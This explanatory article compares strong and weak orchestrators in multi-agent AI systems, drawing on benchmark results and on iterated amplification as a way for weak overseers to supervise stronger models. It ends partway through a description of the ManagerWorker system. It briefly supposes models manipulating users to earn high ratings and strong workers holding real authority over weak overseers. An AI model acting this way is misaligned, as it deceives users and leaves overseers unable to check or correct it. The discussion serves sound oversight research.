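# Strong and weak orchestrators in AI agent systems: which way capability runs, and how it compares with iterated amplification

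## What orchestrators and workers do, and what it means to be the stronger one

In an orchestrator–worker system, one AI language model (the orchestrator) splits a task among other language models (its workers, or subagents) and builds an answer from their results. Developers use these systems mostly for web research and programming, where nobody can predict how many steps a job will take.

Usually the orchestrator is the more capable model and its workers are cheaper ones. This arrangement can be called strong-over-weak. Some systems use the reverse, weak-over-strong, and put a small model in charge of stronger ones. The reversed arrangement looks much like iterated amplification, a proposal from AI safety research for supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. Experiments can test whether a weak orchestrator can make good use of stronger workers, but the results are easy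 to misread unless it is clear what "stronger" means and what baseline the team's score should beat.

### From a question to an answer

A language model alone takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the surrounding software lets it act. The model writes a tool call, a short structured request such as a web search with its search terms. The software runs the request and feeds the result back as new text, and the model writes its next call. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes this loop formally. At step $t$, the agent has a history $h_t$ of its past actions and observations. The model picks an action $\alpha_t = \pi(h_t)$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t = E(\alpha_t)$. Adding both to the history gives $h_{t+1}$.

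That history has to fit into the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long search overflows the window, which is one practical reason for using several agents. Each worker fills its own window with web pages and passes on only the findings.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the whole sequence for a product built on the company's Claude models. One of its test questions asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, first works out an approach and saves its plan to an external memory, because the system truncates a context that grows past 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents and writes each one a brief, which for this question might cover a batch of companies. Each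 subagent searches, uses the results to refine its next query, and reports back. The lead agent reads the reports and, if it decides something is missing, creates more subagents or changes the plan. Once it has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims to their sources, and the user gets the report. The multi-agent system found the board members, but a single agent running one slow search after another did not.

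### The orchestrator's four jobs

The lead agent in that example splits the task, assigns the parts, judges the results and combines them. A model can be good at some of these jobs and poor at others.

An orchestrator has to judge a task's structure before any of the work is done. Early versions of Anthropic's research system launched 50 subagents for simple queries, and Anthropic eventually wrote rules of thumb into the prompt, including one agent with three to ten tool calls for simple fact-finding and more than ten subagents for complex research. Some tasks split badly whichever model splits them. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with teams across six benchmarks. In relative terms, teams with a central orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where one worker can study revenue while another studies costs, but 50.3% lower on PlanCraft, a planning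 game in which each step depends on earlier ones. In the experiments of *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), the orchestrator largely learned to mirror the structure of its tasks when it created subagents, but even then it did not necessarily score higher than a single agent.

Assigning means choosing a worker, writing its brief and giving it access to the right files and tools. When the lead agent in Anthropic's system gave instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that to choose a worker, an agent needs a good model of what the others can do and of its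 own abilities, since it could always do the job itself. Xiong, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWARENA-TEAM*, had twelve models manage the same fixed team of workers. All twelve gave workers too much access, and under every manager the workers opened fewer than half of the files it had granted them.

The difficulty of judging a worker's output depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues contrast work that a machine can verify, such as a formal proof, with open-ended research, where the delegator must either trust the worker or commit substantial resources to oversight. A weak orchestrator with stronger workers can run a test suite on code it could never have written, but it may have no good way to tell a sound literature review from one that is merely plausible. Managers also make mistakes when the evidence is available. In one scenario from Xiong and colleagues, a manager took a wrong humidity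 reading from a text transcript when it should have sent a specialist worker to the original recording or image. Some evidence suggests that a central check helps. Kim and colleagues measured an error amplification of 17.2 times in teams whose agents worked in isolation, against 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator that validated results. But error amplification did not significantly predict final scores once they controlled for other features of coordination, so the check may help less than that contrast suggests.

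Combining the workers' results takes more than putting their reports together. Xiong and colleagues score only the finished deliverable, so a manager that faithfully relays correct reports can still fail. In one of their cases, the manager acknowledged a pending correction in conversation but never made it in the document. The orchestrator also works from summaries, so it misses anything a worker left out of its report unless it asks.

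These jobs may be harder for weaker models. *The Harness Effect* (2026) compares six models on eight capabilities with and without an added orchestration layer. With the layer, scores rose in 30 of the 48 cases and fell in seven. All seven drops were in three of the less capable models, and six were in the capabilities that involve the most orchestration. The drops reported for tool use were modest, between 0.04 and 0.15, and the pattern is based on few cases.

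Some systems don't give the orchestrator all four jobs. In a planner–executor team, the planner writes a plan and the executor carries out all of it, so the executor also does the judging and combining. By contrast, the orchestrator in *AOrchestra* (2026) cannot act on the environment and has only two tools, one for delegating and one for finishing. Results from one design may not apply to the other.

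### Authority and capability

The orchestrator has authority over the workers, which means it assigns tasks and decides when the work is finished. Capability is separate, and the more capable model is the one that would score higher working alone. A hospital administrator can schedule surgeons without being able to operate, and a small model can likewise direct a larger one.

Giving a weaker model authority over a stronger one can cause two opposite problems. The first is that the worker defers too much. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a gap in rank, experience and skill can be so steep that people stop speaking up. They warn that a model may tend not to challenge a request because its training favours agreeing and following instructions. A strong worker might therefore carry out a weak orchestrator's bad brief exactly as written. The second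 problem is that the orchestrator may have authority in name only. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this distinction to AI tools that advise managers. A system that draws up the options can acquire real authority while the manager keeps the formal sign-off. A weak orchestrator that has to accept whatever its strong worker reports is in much the same position as that manager.

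It is safest to call one model stronger than another only if it scores higher when working alone on the task in question. Price and size can be misleading substitutes for that score. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, more than twelve times MiniMax-M2.7's prices of $0.40 and $1.60. Yet on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tool use, a team with Opus as both planner and executor scored 51.3%, while a team with MiniMax in both roles scored 68.5%. The Opus team led on a software-engineering benchmark, 66.4% to 20.2%. These are scores for two-role teams, so they only approximate what each model would do alone. If they are a fair guide, putting MiniMax in charge of Opus would be weak-over-strong for fixing software and strong-over-weak for using tools.

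Other measurements support this. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.45 between a general index of model intelligence and the models' average solo scores on their six benchmarks. *Collective Emergent Alignment* (2026) sorts its models into tiers by their measured scores on a question-answering benchmark, and the tiers don't follow brand. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, is in the strong tier, while GPT-5.6 Terra is in the middle tier and Claude Haiku 4.5 is in the weak one.

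Skill at orchestrating is another separate kind of strength, and a model's price predicts it poorly. Among the managers that Xiong and colleagues tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46.4% at a cost of $1.70 a run, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48.5% at $39.70. But all twelve managers directed the same modest workers. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger pool of workers might let a sloppier manager succeed "by absorbing the slack", which is more or less the hope behind putting a weak orchestrator over strong workers. They leave that question open.

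With one weak model and one strong model there are four possible teams.

| | Weak worker | Strong worker |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak orchestrator** | Weak-over-weak: the cheap model in both roles | Weak-over-strong: the cheap model directs the better one |
| **Strong orchestrator** | Strong-over-weak: the usual commercial arrangement | Strong-over-strong: the better model in both roles |

Moving along a row changes only the worker, and moving down a column changes only the orchestrator, so a study that fills all four cells can show which role limits the team. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) covers part of this grid on GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 23.0 with workers of its own size and 23.6 with workers four times as large, so the larger workers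 barely improved the score.

### What a weak-over-strong team has to beat

The four cells omit the strong model working without an orchestrator, a comparison more important than any of them. We can test a weak-over-strong team in three ways.

1. It beats the weak model working alone.
2. It matches the strong worker working alone, at lower cost.
3. It beats the strong worker working alone.

A team with a weak orchestrator and a strong worker can easily beat the weak model alone. If the orchestrator only forwards the user's question to the worker, word for word, and returns the reply, the team scores about as well as the strong model. Its improvement over the weak model is then about the gap between the two models, and comes entirely from the worker.

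The same forwarding trick fails both of the other tests, because it can match the strong model's score but not exceed it, and it costs slightly more once the orchestrator's tokens are included. To pass either test, the weak model must improve the answer or save the strong model some work. That is why a weak orchestrator counts as harnessing a stronger worker only if it matches the worker's score at a lower cost or exceeds that score.

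Whether a strong-over-weak team looks successful can also depend on the baseline. *BrainAgent* (2026), which describes a system for analysing brain signals, reports that small models do better under a stronger supervisor. The small Qwen-Flash averaged 0.84 under the larger Qwen-Max, but Qwen-Max scored 0.90 on its own. The team improves on the small model but does worse than the large one, so it is worth using only if it saves enough money.

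A fair worker-alone baseline gives the strongest worker the whole task, with the same tools and token budget as the team. Comparisons most easily get the budget wrong. When Anthropic analysed performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens used alone explained 80% of the variance. Multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as ordinary chats. A team that outscores a single model may therefore just have used more tokens, and the single model might have caught up with the same budget. Kim and colleagues held tools, prompts and total tokens equal, and found that moving from one agent to several changed performance by an average of −0.3%, with individual results ranging from −70.0% to +80.8%.

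### Orchestrators and routers

Routing is a simpler way to cut costs by matching models to tasks, and it involves no orchestration. A router looks at each request and picks a model to answer it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* gives the example of sending easy questions to the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and hard ones to the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the orchestrator–workers pattern, a central model instead breaks the task down, delegates the pieces and combines the results.

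Of the four jobs, a router only assigns, and it assigns whole requests, though some routers also do a little judging. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) separates systems that choose a model before any output exists from systems that check a first answer and pass the request up to another model if the answer seems poor. Neither kind has to split a problem or combine partial answers, so a router's success gives little evidence about whether a weak model can direct a strong one through a long task. A standard router can also pick the best model for each call separately, whereas *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026) finds that the best model for one role in a team depends on which models fill the other roles.

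The border between routing and orchestration is not sharp. The small router model in *xRouter* (2025), built for instance on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, can answer a question itself, pass it to one outside model, or query several models and have their replies combined. *LLMRouter* (2026) defines routing broadly enough to include sending out sub-queries and aggregating the responses, which is orchestration by the definitions used here. For systems like these, it is better to check which of the four jobs the small model does than to rely on the label.

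## How iterated amplification divides the work between a weak overseer and strong models

In iterated amplification, a person does the orchestrator's four jobs, which are splitting a question, giving the parts to copies of an AI model, judging their answers and combining them. The team's answer then becomes training data for the model, so in the next round the same person directs more capable workers. If the process goes well, the workers end up far more capable than the person directing them.

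*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sets out iterated amplification and tests it on small problems. Paul Christiano had been developing the idea in online posts since 2016.

### Tasks that nobody can grade

A model learns from a training signal, a measure of how good its answers are. A program can provide this signal for a game of Go by working out who won, and people can provide it for photographs by supplying the right labels. But a design for a city's transit system is too complicated for one person to judge well, and it takes years to see how the finished system performs.

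Developers can fall back on a proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction, but a model that learns to maximise it may manipulate people into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid the proxy by building a training signal for the large task from smaller tasks that people can handle.

OpenAI's plain-language account of the method, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), gives its two assumptions. A person must be able to break a task into clear smaller pieces and do the smallest ones unaided. To defend a computer network, for example, someone might consider attacks on the servers, then attacks on the routers, then how the two might interact. The smallest piece might be deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

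### One round

Christiano and colleagues write $H$ for the human expert, $X$ for the model, and $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the team of $H$ and several copies of $X$. To answer a question $Q$, $H$ thinks of a helpful subquestion $Q_1$, and a copy of $X$ returns the answer $A_1 = X(Q_1)$. $H$ reads that answer and asks another subquestion. After $k$ subquestions, $H$ writes the final answer $A$.

In one of Christiano's early examples, a person asks a model whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The model can't answer, so the person asks it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms). From these answers, the person concludes that sugar is about six times as soluble. The model could supply all the facts but had not combined them to answer the original question.

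Training then teaches $X$ to go straight from $Q$ to $A$, without $H$ or the subquestions. This step is called distillation, because it packs the work of a slow team into one fast model. The critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* gives the whole scheme as a recursion, which in the notation used here is

$$X_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}(\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X_n)).$$

$H$ has no subscript because the same person, with the same abilities, takes part in every round.

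AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, learned through a similar loop. Its neural network suggested moves, a search used those suggestions to look ahead and find better moves, and the network then learned to predict what the search would choose. But amplification has no outside check like the rules of Go, which determine who won. What counts as a good answer depends only on what $H$ chooses to ask and how $H$ weighs the replies, so $H$ stays in charge even after becoming the least capable member of the team.

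### A learned stand-in for the overseer

A person can't answer the huge number of questions that training requires. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, $H'$, to imitate the way $H$ splits questions and combines answers. Four processes run at the same time:

1. $H$ and copies of $X$ answer some questions, and the system records the full transcript of each, $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
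2. $H'$ learns from these transcripts to predict $H$'s subquestions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes $H$'s place and, with copies of $X$, answers many more questions.
4. $X$ learns to reproduce those answers directly.

At first $X$ answers at random, so $H$ can answer only the questions that need no help. $X$ learns to copy those answers. $H$ can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that $X$ can answer, and $X$ learns to copy the resulting answers too. $H'$ also has to keep learning, because the replies it interprets keep changing.

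By the end of training, $H'$ can split questions and combine answers, and it directs a model that can solve whole problems. It is the closest thing in the scheme to the small orchestrators in today's agent systems. But $H'$ learns only to imitate $H$, and it isn't rewarded for finding ways to split the question that get better results.

### The experiments

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five problems with known solutions. In one, the model gets a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after, say, 20 shuffles. $H$ can look up the result of only one shuffle, so it asks $X$ where the item is after 10 shuffles, then asks where an item in that position would be after 10 more.

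| Task | How $H$ splits it | Times the experiment consulted $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffling | Ask for half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Evaluating a variable defined by other variables | Look up its definition, then ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
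| Finding the label of a connected group of points | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Finding the shortest route through a network | Ask for the first stop, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

$X$ learned all five tasks with only modestly more training steps than a model trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, because the team had to produce each answer before $X$ could learn from it. The overseer's share of the work was small. As the table shows, amplification consulted $H$ at most 24,000 times, whereas the comparison model needed tens of millions of correct answers.

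The shortest-route task also shows how an overseer can judge answers that it couldn't have produced. When $X$ proposes a first stop, $H$ checks that a direct link to that stop exists, and if there is none, $H$ either rejects the answer or tries another stop. This check takes little work and catches some mistakes, but it misses a linked stop that lies on a long detour. To choose between two linked stops, $H$ has to ask $X$ for more distances, so $H$'s judgement depends partly on the model it is judging.

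These results show that the training loop can work when good ways of splitting the task exist. The $H$ in the experiments was a short program written by people who already knew how to divide each problem. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments did not test whether humans can break down interesting real-world tasks.

### HCH, the idealised version

Christiano describes the ideal behind the scheme with a thought experiment in which a man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine to help him. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

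HCH is a tree in which every node is the same person, Hugh. If each Hugh may consult ten others, the top three levels contain 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 Hughs, and the top seven contain more than a million. Nobody could build the full tree, but it defines what a trained model should approximate. Christiano offered it as the most precise description he had of what a person would conclude after ideal reflection. He also thought that if Hugh is more cautious about what he asks and accepts, the tree is more likely to reflect his wishes but can do less.

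In one version of HCH, each copy answers once and disappears. In another, called strong HCH, Hugh can continue the conversation with the same copy. Once a trained model has replaced the copies and become more capable than Hugh, he could give one copy the whole question and keep telling it to carry on. The result might be better than a single quick reply because the copy gets longer to work, but Hugh would contribute almost nothing, much like an orchestrator that forwards the user's request word for word.

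### How the overseer becomes the weaker party

Counting the failed logins in a long log file is a task that shows when the overseer falls behind. Suppose the overseer $H$ can read 10 lines or add up 10 numbers at once, and may call the model $X$ 10 times. At the start, $X$ can count reliably in only 5 lines.

In the first round, $H$ cuts a 50-line log into ten pieces of 5 lines, gives one to each copy of $X$, and adds up the ten counts. $X$ then trains on the team's answers until it can handle 50 lines alone. In the second round, $H$ does the same with a 500-line log, cut into ten pieces of 50 lines.

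| Round | $H$ alone | $X$ alone, before the round | Team, and $X$ after training | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 lines | 5 lines | 50 lines | Strong-over-weak |
| 2 | 10 lines | 50 lines | 500 lines | Weak-over-strong |
| 3 | 10 lines | 500 lines | 5,000 lines | Weak-over-strong |

After $n$ rounds, $X$ can handle $5 \times 10^n$ lines, while $H$ can still read only 10 lines. Only the first round is strong-over-weak. $H$ can keep directing the work because $H$'s part never gets harder. In every round, $H$ marks out ten pieces and adds ten numbers without reading the log.

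Judging gets harder as the pieces get longer. In the first round $H$ can check any count by reading the 5 lines, but in the second the pieces are 50 lines long and $H$ can't read one in full. $H$ could ask two more copies to count half a piece each and check whether their counts add up to the first one, but that uses up calls and misses any mistake that all the copies share.

The table also assumes that $X$ learns perfectly. If each of ten copies is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, all ten are right about 90% of the time. If $X$ learns to reproduce those answers, errors included, the next round gets all ten pieces right about 37% of the time. Errors also compounded in the shuffling experiment, where the team was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than $X$ was at the level below, but the loss was small enough for the method to work.

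### When the pieces have to be compared

Counting failed logins is easy to divide because the count in one part of a file doesn't depend on the other parts. Many questions are harder to divide. Suppose $H$ wants to know whether a 500-line lease contradicts itself, and $X$ can read 50 lines. Line 30 lets the tenant leave on a month's notice, and line 430 binds the tenant for five years. If $H$ cuts the lease into ten sections and gives each to a copy of $X$, no copy sees both lines. Each correctly reports that its own section is consistent, and $H$ wrongly concludes that the whole lease is too.

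To be sure of finding the contradiction, $H$ has to show every pair of clauses together to at least one copy. $H$ could cut the lease into 20 blocks of 25 lines and give each copy two blocks to compare. There are 190 pairs of blocks, so this would take 190 calls, 19 times as many as $H$ is allowed. A lease twice as long would need about four times as many calls.

More rounds of training can overcome the limit, but slowly. With ten calls, $H$ can divide a document into five blocks and give each of the ten pairs of blocks to a different copy of the model, so each copy reads two-fifths of the document. The length of document the model can handle then grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round instead of ten, and getting from 5 lines to 500 takes six rounds instead of two. If a contradiction depends on three clauses, perhaps because one of them defines a term, each copy has to read three of the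 five blocks, and the length grows by a factor of only about 1.7 per round.

$H$ could instead ask each copy to list the clauses about ending the lease, then compare the lists. This takes much less work, but $H$ has to guess the right topic in advance, and the copies have to recognize that a clause headed "Term" is relevant. OpenAI's network example has the same difficulty. It lists "Consider how the two attacks might interact" as one of three subtasks, but that subtask may be most of the problem.

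Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model $X$ may learn to treat a problem as a whole, which can be far more efficient than dividing it into pieces. But $X$ learns from the team's answers, so the team has to find the contradictions first. In his earlier posts, Christiano called a barrier of this kind an obstruction. An obstruction divides all possible systems into a lower and an upper group, and amplifying a system from the lower group never produces one as good as any in the upper group.

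### Whether a limited overseer can split hard questions

The scheme depends on $H$ and several copies of $X$ together outperforming a single copy. Christiano and colleagues think this is likely, because human organisations often outperform individuals, and a team of copies should be easier to run because it has no careers or rivalries to manage. The copies can work one after another when a task can't run in parallel. The team can also be very inefficient, because $X$ can learn from even a small improvement over a single copy.

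"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" uses the transit example to show how a real question might be split. A person comparing two designs could ask which is more useful, which costs more and what might go wrong with each. To judge usefulness, they could ask about particular routes and groups of passengers. To estimate cost, they could ask about comparable projects and their maintenance bills. The person then decides how much each consideration matters, and $X$, the model being trained, is meant to learn those value judgements as well as the facts.

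"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" also suggests that a sophisticated $X$, the model being trained, could eventually propose the subquestions itself. That would help an overseer who doesn't know where to begin, but it weakens the reason for having an overseer. An overseer who takes the plan from the model and can't tell whether it's good has handed over much of their authority.

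Critics cite human organisations as evidence against amplification, arguing that companies are bad at dividing intellectual work even when everyone means well. One engineer described hardware projects in which the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, which nobody would have found if the laser and software teams had each kept to their own part. Defenders reply that organisations still achieve things no individual could, and that amplification needs only to produce some improvement.

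The research organisation Ought tried a version of this with people. Participants took turns of about five minutes on mathematical programming puzzles and left notes for the next person. According to a critic's second-hand account, people spent their turns catching up on the notes, until someone ignored the notes and solved the puzzle alone. This is weak evidence against amplification, since a chain of people passing on notes is quite different from an overseer who asks separate subquestions. But it shows that explaining a problem can take more effort than sharing the work saves.

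Christiano himself raised a deeper objection, about understanding. In his example, a person who has never studied calculus and works for only one day has to produce a good textbook on general relativity with the help of copies of themselves. No copy could learn the subject in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread across the whole team. He called this a hard problem. One guess in the later discussion was that it would take ten levels of delegation with ten calls at each, or billions of working days.

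Critics also see a danger if such a team succeeds. People who follow instructions they don't understand can't steer the result, however good their intentions, and they might be carrying out a harmful plan one harmless step at a time. Christiano replied that he didn't assume a team of well-meaning parts must be well-meaning as a whole. He hoped to start with agents that pursue nothing harmful and combine them in ways that don't introduce harmful aims. He thought much of the disagreement was about whether intellectual work can be divided, and wanted to settle it with experiments on simple tasks.

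Critics also worry that wrong answers will reach the top. An overseer choosing between reports tends to pick the most persuasive one, and in a huge tree a few wrong answers will be very persuasive. Some defenders point out that copies with the same goals have no motive to mislead each other, which removes a major source of trouble in real organisations. But an honest mistake can also be persuasive, and a weak overseer is less able to spot it.

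The objection that best fits weak-over-strong teams compares the overseer to a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and hires a lawyer who knows contract law. Critics expect the pair to write a worse contract than an owner who also knew the law, because the owner can't see which legal details matter and the lawyer can't see which business details do. The comparison suggests a limit on what a weak overseer can get from a strong worker, but the arrangement may still help, since the owner is likely to get a better contract with the lawyer than without one.

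Christiano later came to think amplification was unlikely to keep working indefinitely without major new ideas, but he saw little sign that this was yet a practical problem for systems only modestly more capable than humans.

### Which arrangement is closer to amplification

Neither arrangement matches the design on every point.

| | Iterated amplification | Strong-over-weak | Weak-over-strong |
|---|---|---|---|
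| **Who is stronger** | The overseer at first, then the workers | The orchestrator | The workers |
| **Who is trusted** | The overseer, whose judgement defines a good answer | The most capable model | The less capable model |
| **Size of the subquestions** | Small enough for the current workers, but soon too large for the overseer | Small enough for cheaper models | Anything up to the whole task |
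| **Workers** | Copies of one model | Often copies of one cheaper model | Sometimes several different models |
| **Does the team's output train the next worker?** | Yes | Usually not | Usually not |

The best argument for weak-over-strong is that it shares amplification's purpose, which is to let people supervise systems that can do things they can't. From the second round of the counting example onwards, $H$ acts like a weak orchestrator, directing workers whose tasks are too big for $H$ to do or check directly. Strong-over-weak resembles only the first round, before the model is useful.

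Trust is also a reason to prefer weak-over-strong. Strong-over-weak gives the most authority to the most capable model, which people may find hardest to check, while a weaker orchestrator may be easier to test and understand. But a small model isn't trustworthy just because it is small. Amplification puts $H$ in charge because the system should serve $H$'s goals, and a developer who picks a small orchestrator to save money has no such reason to trust it.

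A trained $X$ is a single model, and in the counting example it can handle 500 lines alone when $H$ can handle 10, so it is stronger by the test of solo performance. In the ideal, HCH, there is no capability gap, because every node is the same Hugh and what looks like a brilliant worker is many Hughs working together. A small commercial model directing a large one differs from this ideal, because the large model may contain knowledge that no number of copies of the small model could derive.

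The reply is right about an important difference in where the worker's ability comes from. In amplification, $X$ becomes strong by learning from answers that $H$ helped to put together, which is the main reason to hope that its standard for a good answer will match $H$'s. A weak orchestrator lacks this reason when its worker is a strong model that another company trained separately.

The missing training step is a more serious mismatch. In the process Anthropic describes for its research system, the work ends when the user gets the report, and no new worker learns from it. ToolOrchestra, in which a small model directs stronger ones, trains the orchestrator but leaves the workers unchanged. Such systems carry out the amplification step without the distillation step. The combined system may outperform its individual models, but each run starts with the same workers, and users pay for the whole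 system every time.

That difference also changes what counts as success. Amplification needs a team that gives better answers than one copy of $X$, even at ten times the cost, because a single cheap model can then be trained to reproduce the improvement. A deployed team has to be worth its cost on every task, so the fair comparison is with one strong worker on the same budget. A weak orchestrator could therefore be good enough for amplification and still fail to harness its workers. Conversely, a team that only matches its strongest worker at a lower price counts as harnessing, but it doesn't help amplification because its answers give that worker nothing new to learn.

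## Strong models directing cheaper workers

Developers who put a strong model in charge of cheaper ones usually want answers about as good as the strong model's own, at a lower price. Sometimes they get better answers, because several workers can search or read more than a single agent can. It is hard to tell how much of that success comes from the orchestrator's ability and how much from the extra agents and tokens, and the best-known result for this arrangement can't separate the two.

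### Anthropic's Research system

That result comes from the Anthropic research system that found the S&P 500 board members. Claude customers use this system as a feature called Research. In the version Anthropic described in June 2025, the lead agent was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were Claude Sonnet 4, a cheaper model.

The lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, and each makes three or more tool calls at once. Anthropic found that working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. But the lead agent has to wait for the whole batch to finish. It can't redirect a subagent that is searching in the wrong place, and one slow search can hold up everything else.

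Condensed reports also hide how the workers found their material. Human testers noticed that early agents tended to choose pages written to rank highly in search engines over better sources such as academic PDFs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped. Even a very capable orchestrator might have missed the problem if it had seen only a list of findings.

On Anthropic's internal research evaluation, Opus 4 directing Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores. If the figure is a relative improvement on a scale that ends at 100, the single agent scored at most 53, so the test must have been hard for Opus alone. Anthropic also notes that teams of agents do best on questions that split into several independent directions, so the result may not apply to other kinds of work.

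The Research team may have beaten the single agent mostly because it read more, so its win doesn't by itself show that strong models should direct weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that a team typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, and that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in scores on BrowseComp. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised the share explained only to 95%.

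To show that the system succeeded because a stronger model directed weaker ones, Anthropic would have needed to test all four pairings of Opus and Sonnet as orchestrator and worker on the same budget. If Opus directing Opus had scored higher than Opus directing Sonnet, the cheaper workers would have lowered the system's performance rather than contributed to its success.

### Changing the workers under one orchestrator

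Anthropic later ran a test that comes closer to this, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the document on capabilities and safety released with the model. The orchestrator had no search tools and could only start subagents, which searched the web and fetched pages in parallel. The questions came from an internal benchmark of difficult information searches.

| Orchestrator | Subagents | Score |
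|---|---|---|
| None | None (Opus 4.5 works alone) | 74.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 87.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 85.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | 92.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | 66.5% |

Opus directing other copies of Opus beat Opus alone by 17.5 percentage points, so the gain didn't require a capability gap between orchestrator and worker. Replacing those workers with Haiku, the smallest of the three models, reduced the gain by only 5.3 points. Haiku did slightly better than Sonnet as a subagent, but the difference may be noise.

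Changing the orchestrator made a much bigger difference. With Sonnet subagents, the team scored 18.9 points higher under Opus than under Sonnet. Opus directing Haiku subagents did better than a single Opus agent, which in turn did better than Sonnet directing Sonnet subagents. For this kind of search, the model that splits the question and judges the findings seems to matter more than the models that look things up.

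Anthropic reports that Opus was the better orchestrator with every type of subagent, which is discouraging for weak-over-strong teams but doesn't rule them out. The subagents included Opus itself, so Sonnet directing Opus must have scored below 92.3%. But Opus working alone scored only 74.8%, and the reported result doesn't settle whether Sonnet directing Opus would beat that.

Anthropic doesn't say it gave the single agent as many tokens as a whole team, so some of the gap between the single agent and the teams may again come from extra reading. The comparisons between teams are more informative because every team had the same structure. Anthropic advises developers to pair capable orchestrators with cheaper subagents when a task requires gathering information widely.

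Two later system cards test teams without varying the workers' model. In the card for Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic reports that an orchestrator with subagents scored 86.6% on BrowseComp, 2.8 points more than the best single agent. On DeepSearchQA, which asks for exhaustive lists of answers, the team scored 92.5 and the best single agent 91.3. These single agents were much harder to beat because they could summarise their earlier work and continue for up to 10 million tokens. The benchmarks differ from the one used for Opus 4.5, so the margins aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a smaller margin if teams had been winning partly by reading more.

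In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, every agent is a copy of the same model. A team of ten scored 93.6% on BrowseComp, 3.1 points above the best single agent. It also took an estimated one-sixth of the time of a single agent with a 10-million-token limit, based on token counts and tool times. The extra speed and accuracy cost more money. Cheaper workers might reduce that cost, but the tests didn't include any.

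### Coding teams

Programming is harder to divide among agents than research is. In June 2025, Anthropic warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel, and that agents weren't yet good at coordinating in real time. A year later, Anthropic had some success with ProgramBench, in which agents rebuild a program from its compiled version and its documentation. It found that five Opus 5 agents, each working in its own copy of the code, reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent took, though they used more tokens.

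Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also offers orchestration. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic launched a research preview of a feature called dynamic workflows alongside Claude Opus 4.8, for tasks too large for one context window. Claude plans the work and then starts hundreds of subagents in parallel. This counts as strong-over-weak orchestration only when the subagents run on weaker models than the one that plans.

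ManagerWorker is a research system designed to have a strong model direct a weaker one. In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Liu (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4.6 in charge of GPT-5-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, and tested the pair on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, which are based on real issues reported in open-source Python projects. A system solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests.

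The system works through each issue in five phases:

1. The manager reads the issue and writes up to three exploration tasks, such as finding a certain method and reporting how it handles default values.
2. Workers carry out these tasks in parallel and write short reports.
3. The manager either asks for more exploration or writes a plan, which gives the likely cause, the exact changes to make and what to leave alone. After three rounds it has to write the plan.
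4. A worker makes the changes. On the first attempt, it may use its own judgement about the details.
5. The manager reviews the patch and approves it or sends corrections, which the worker must then follow exactly. The system allows three attempts.

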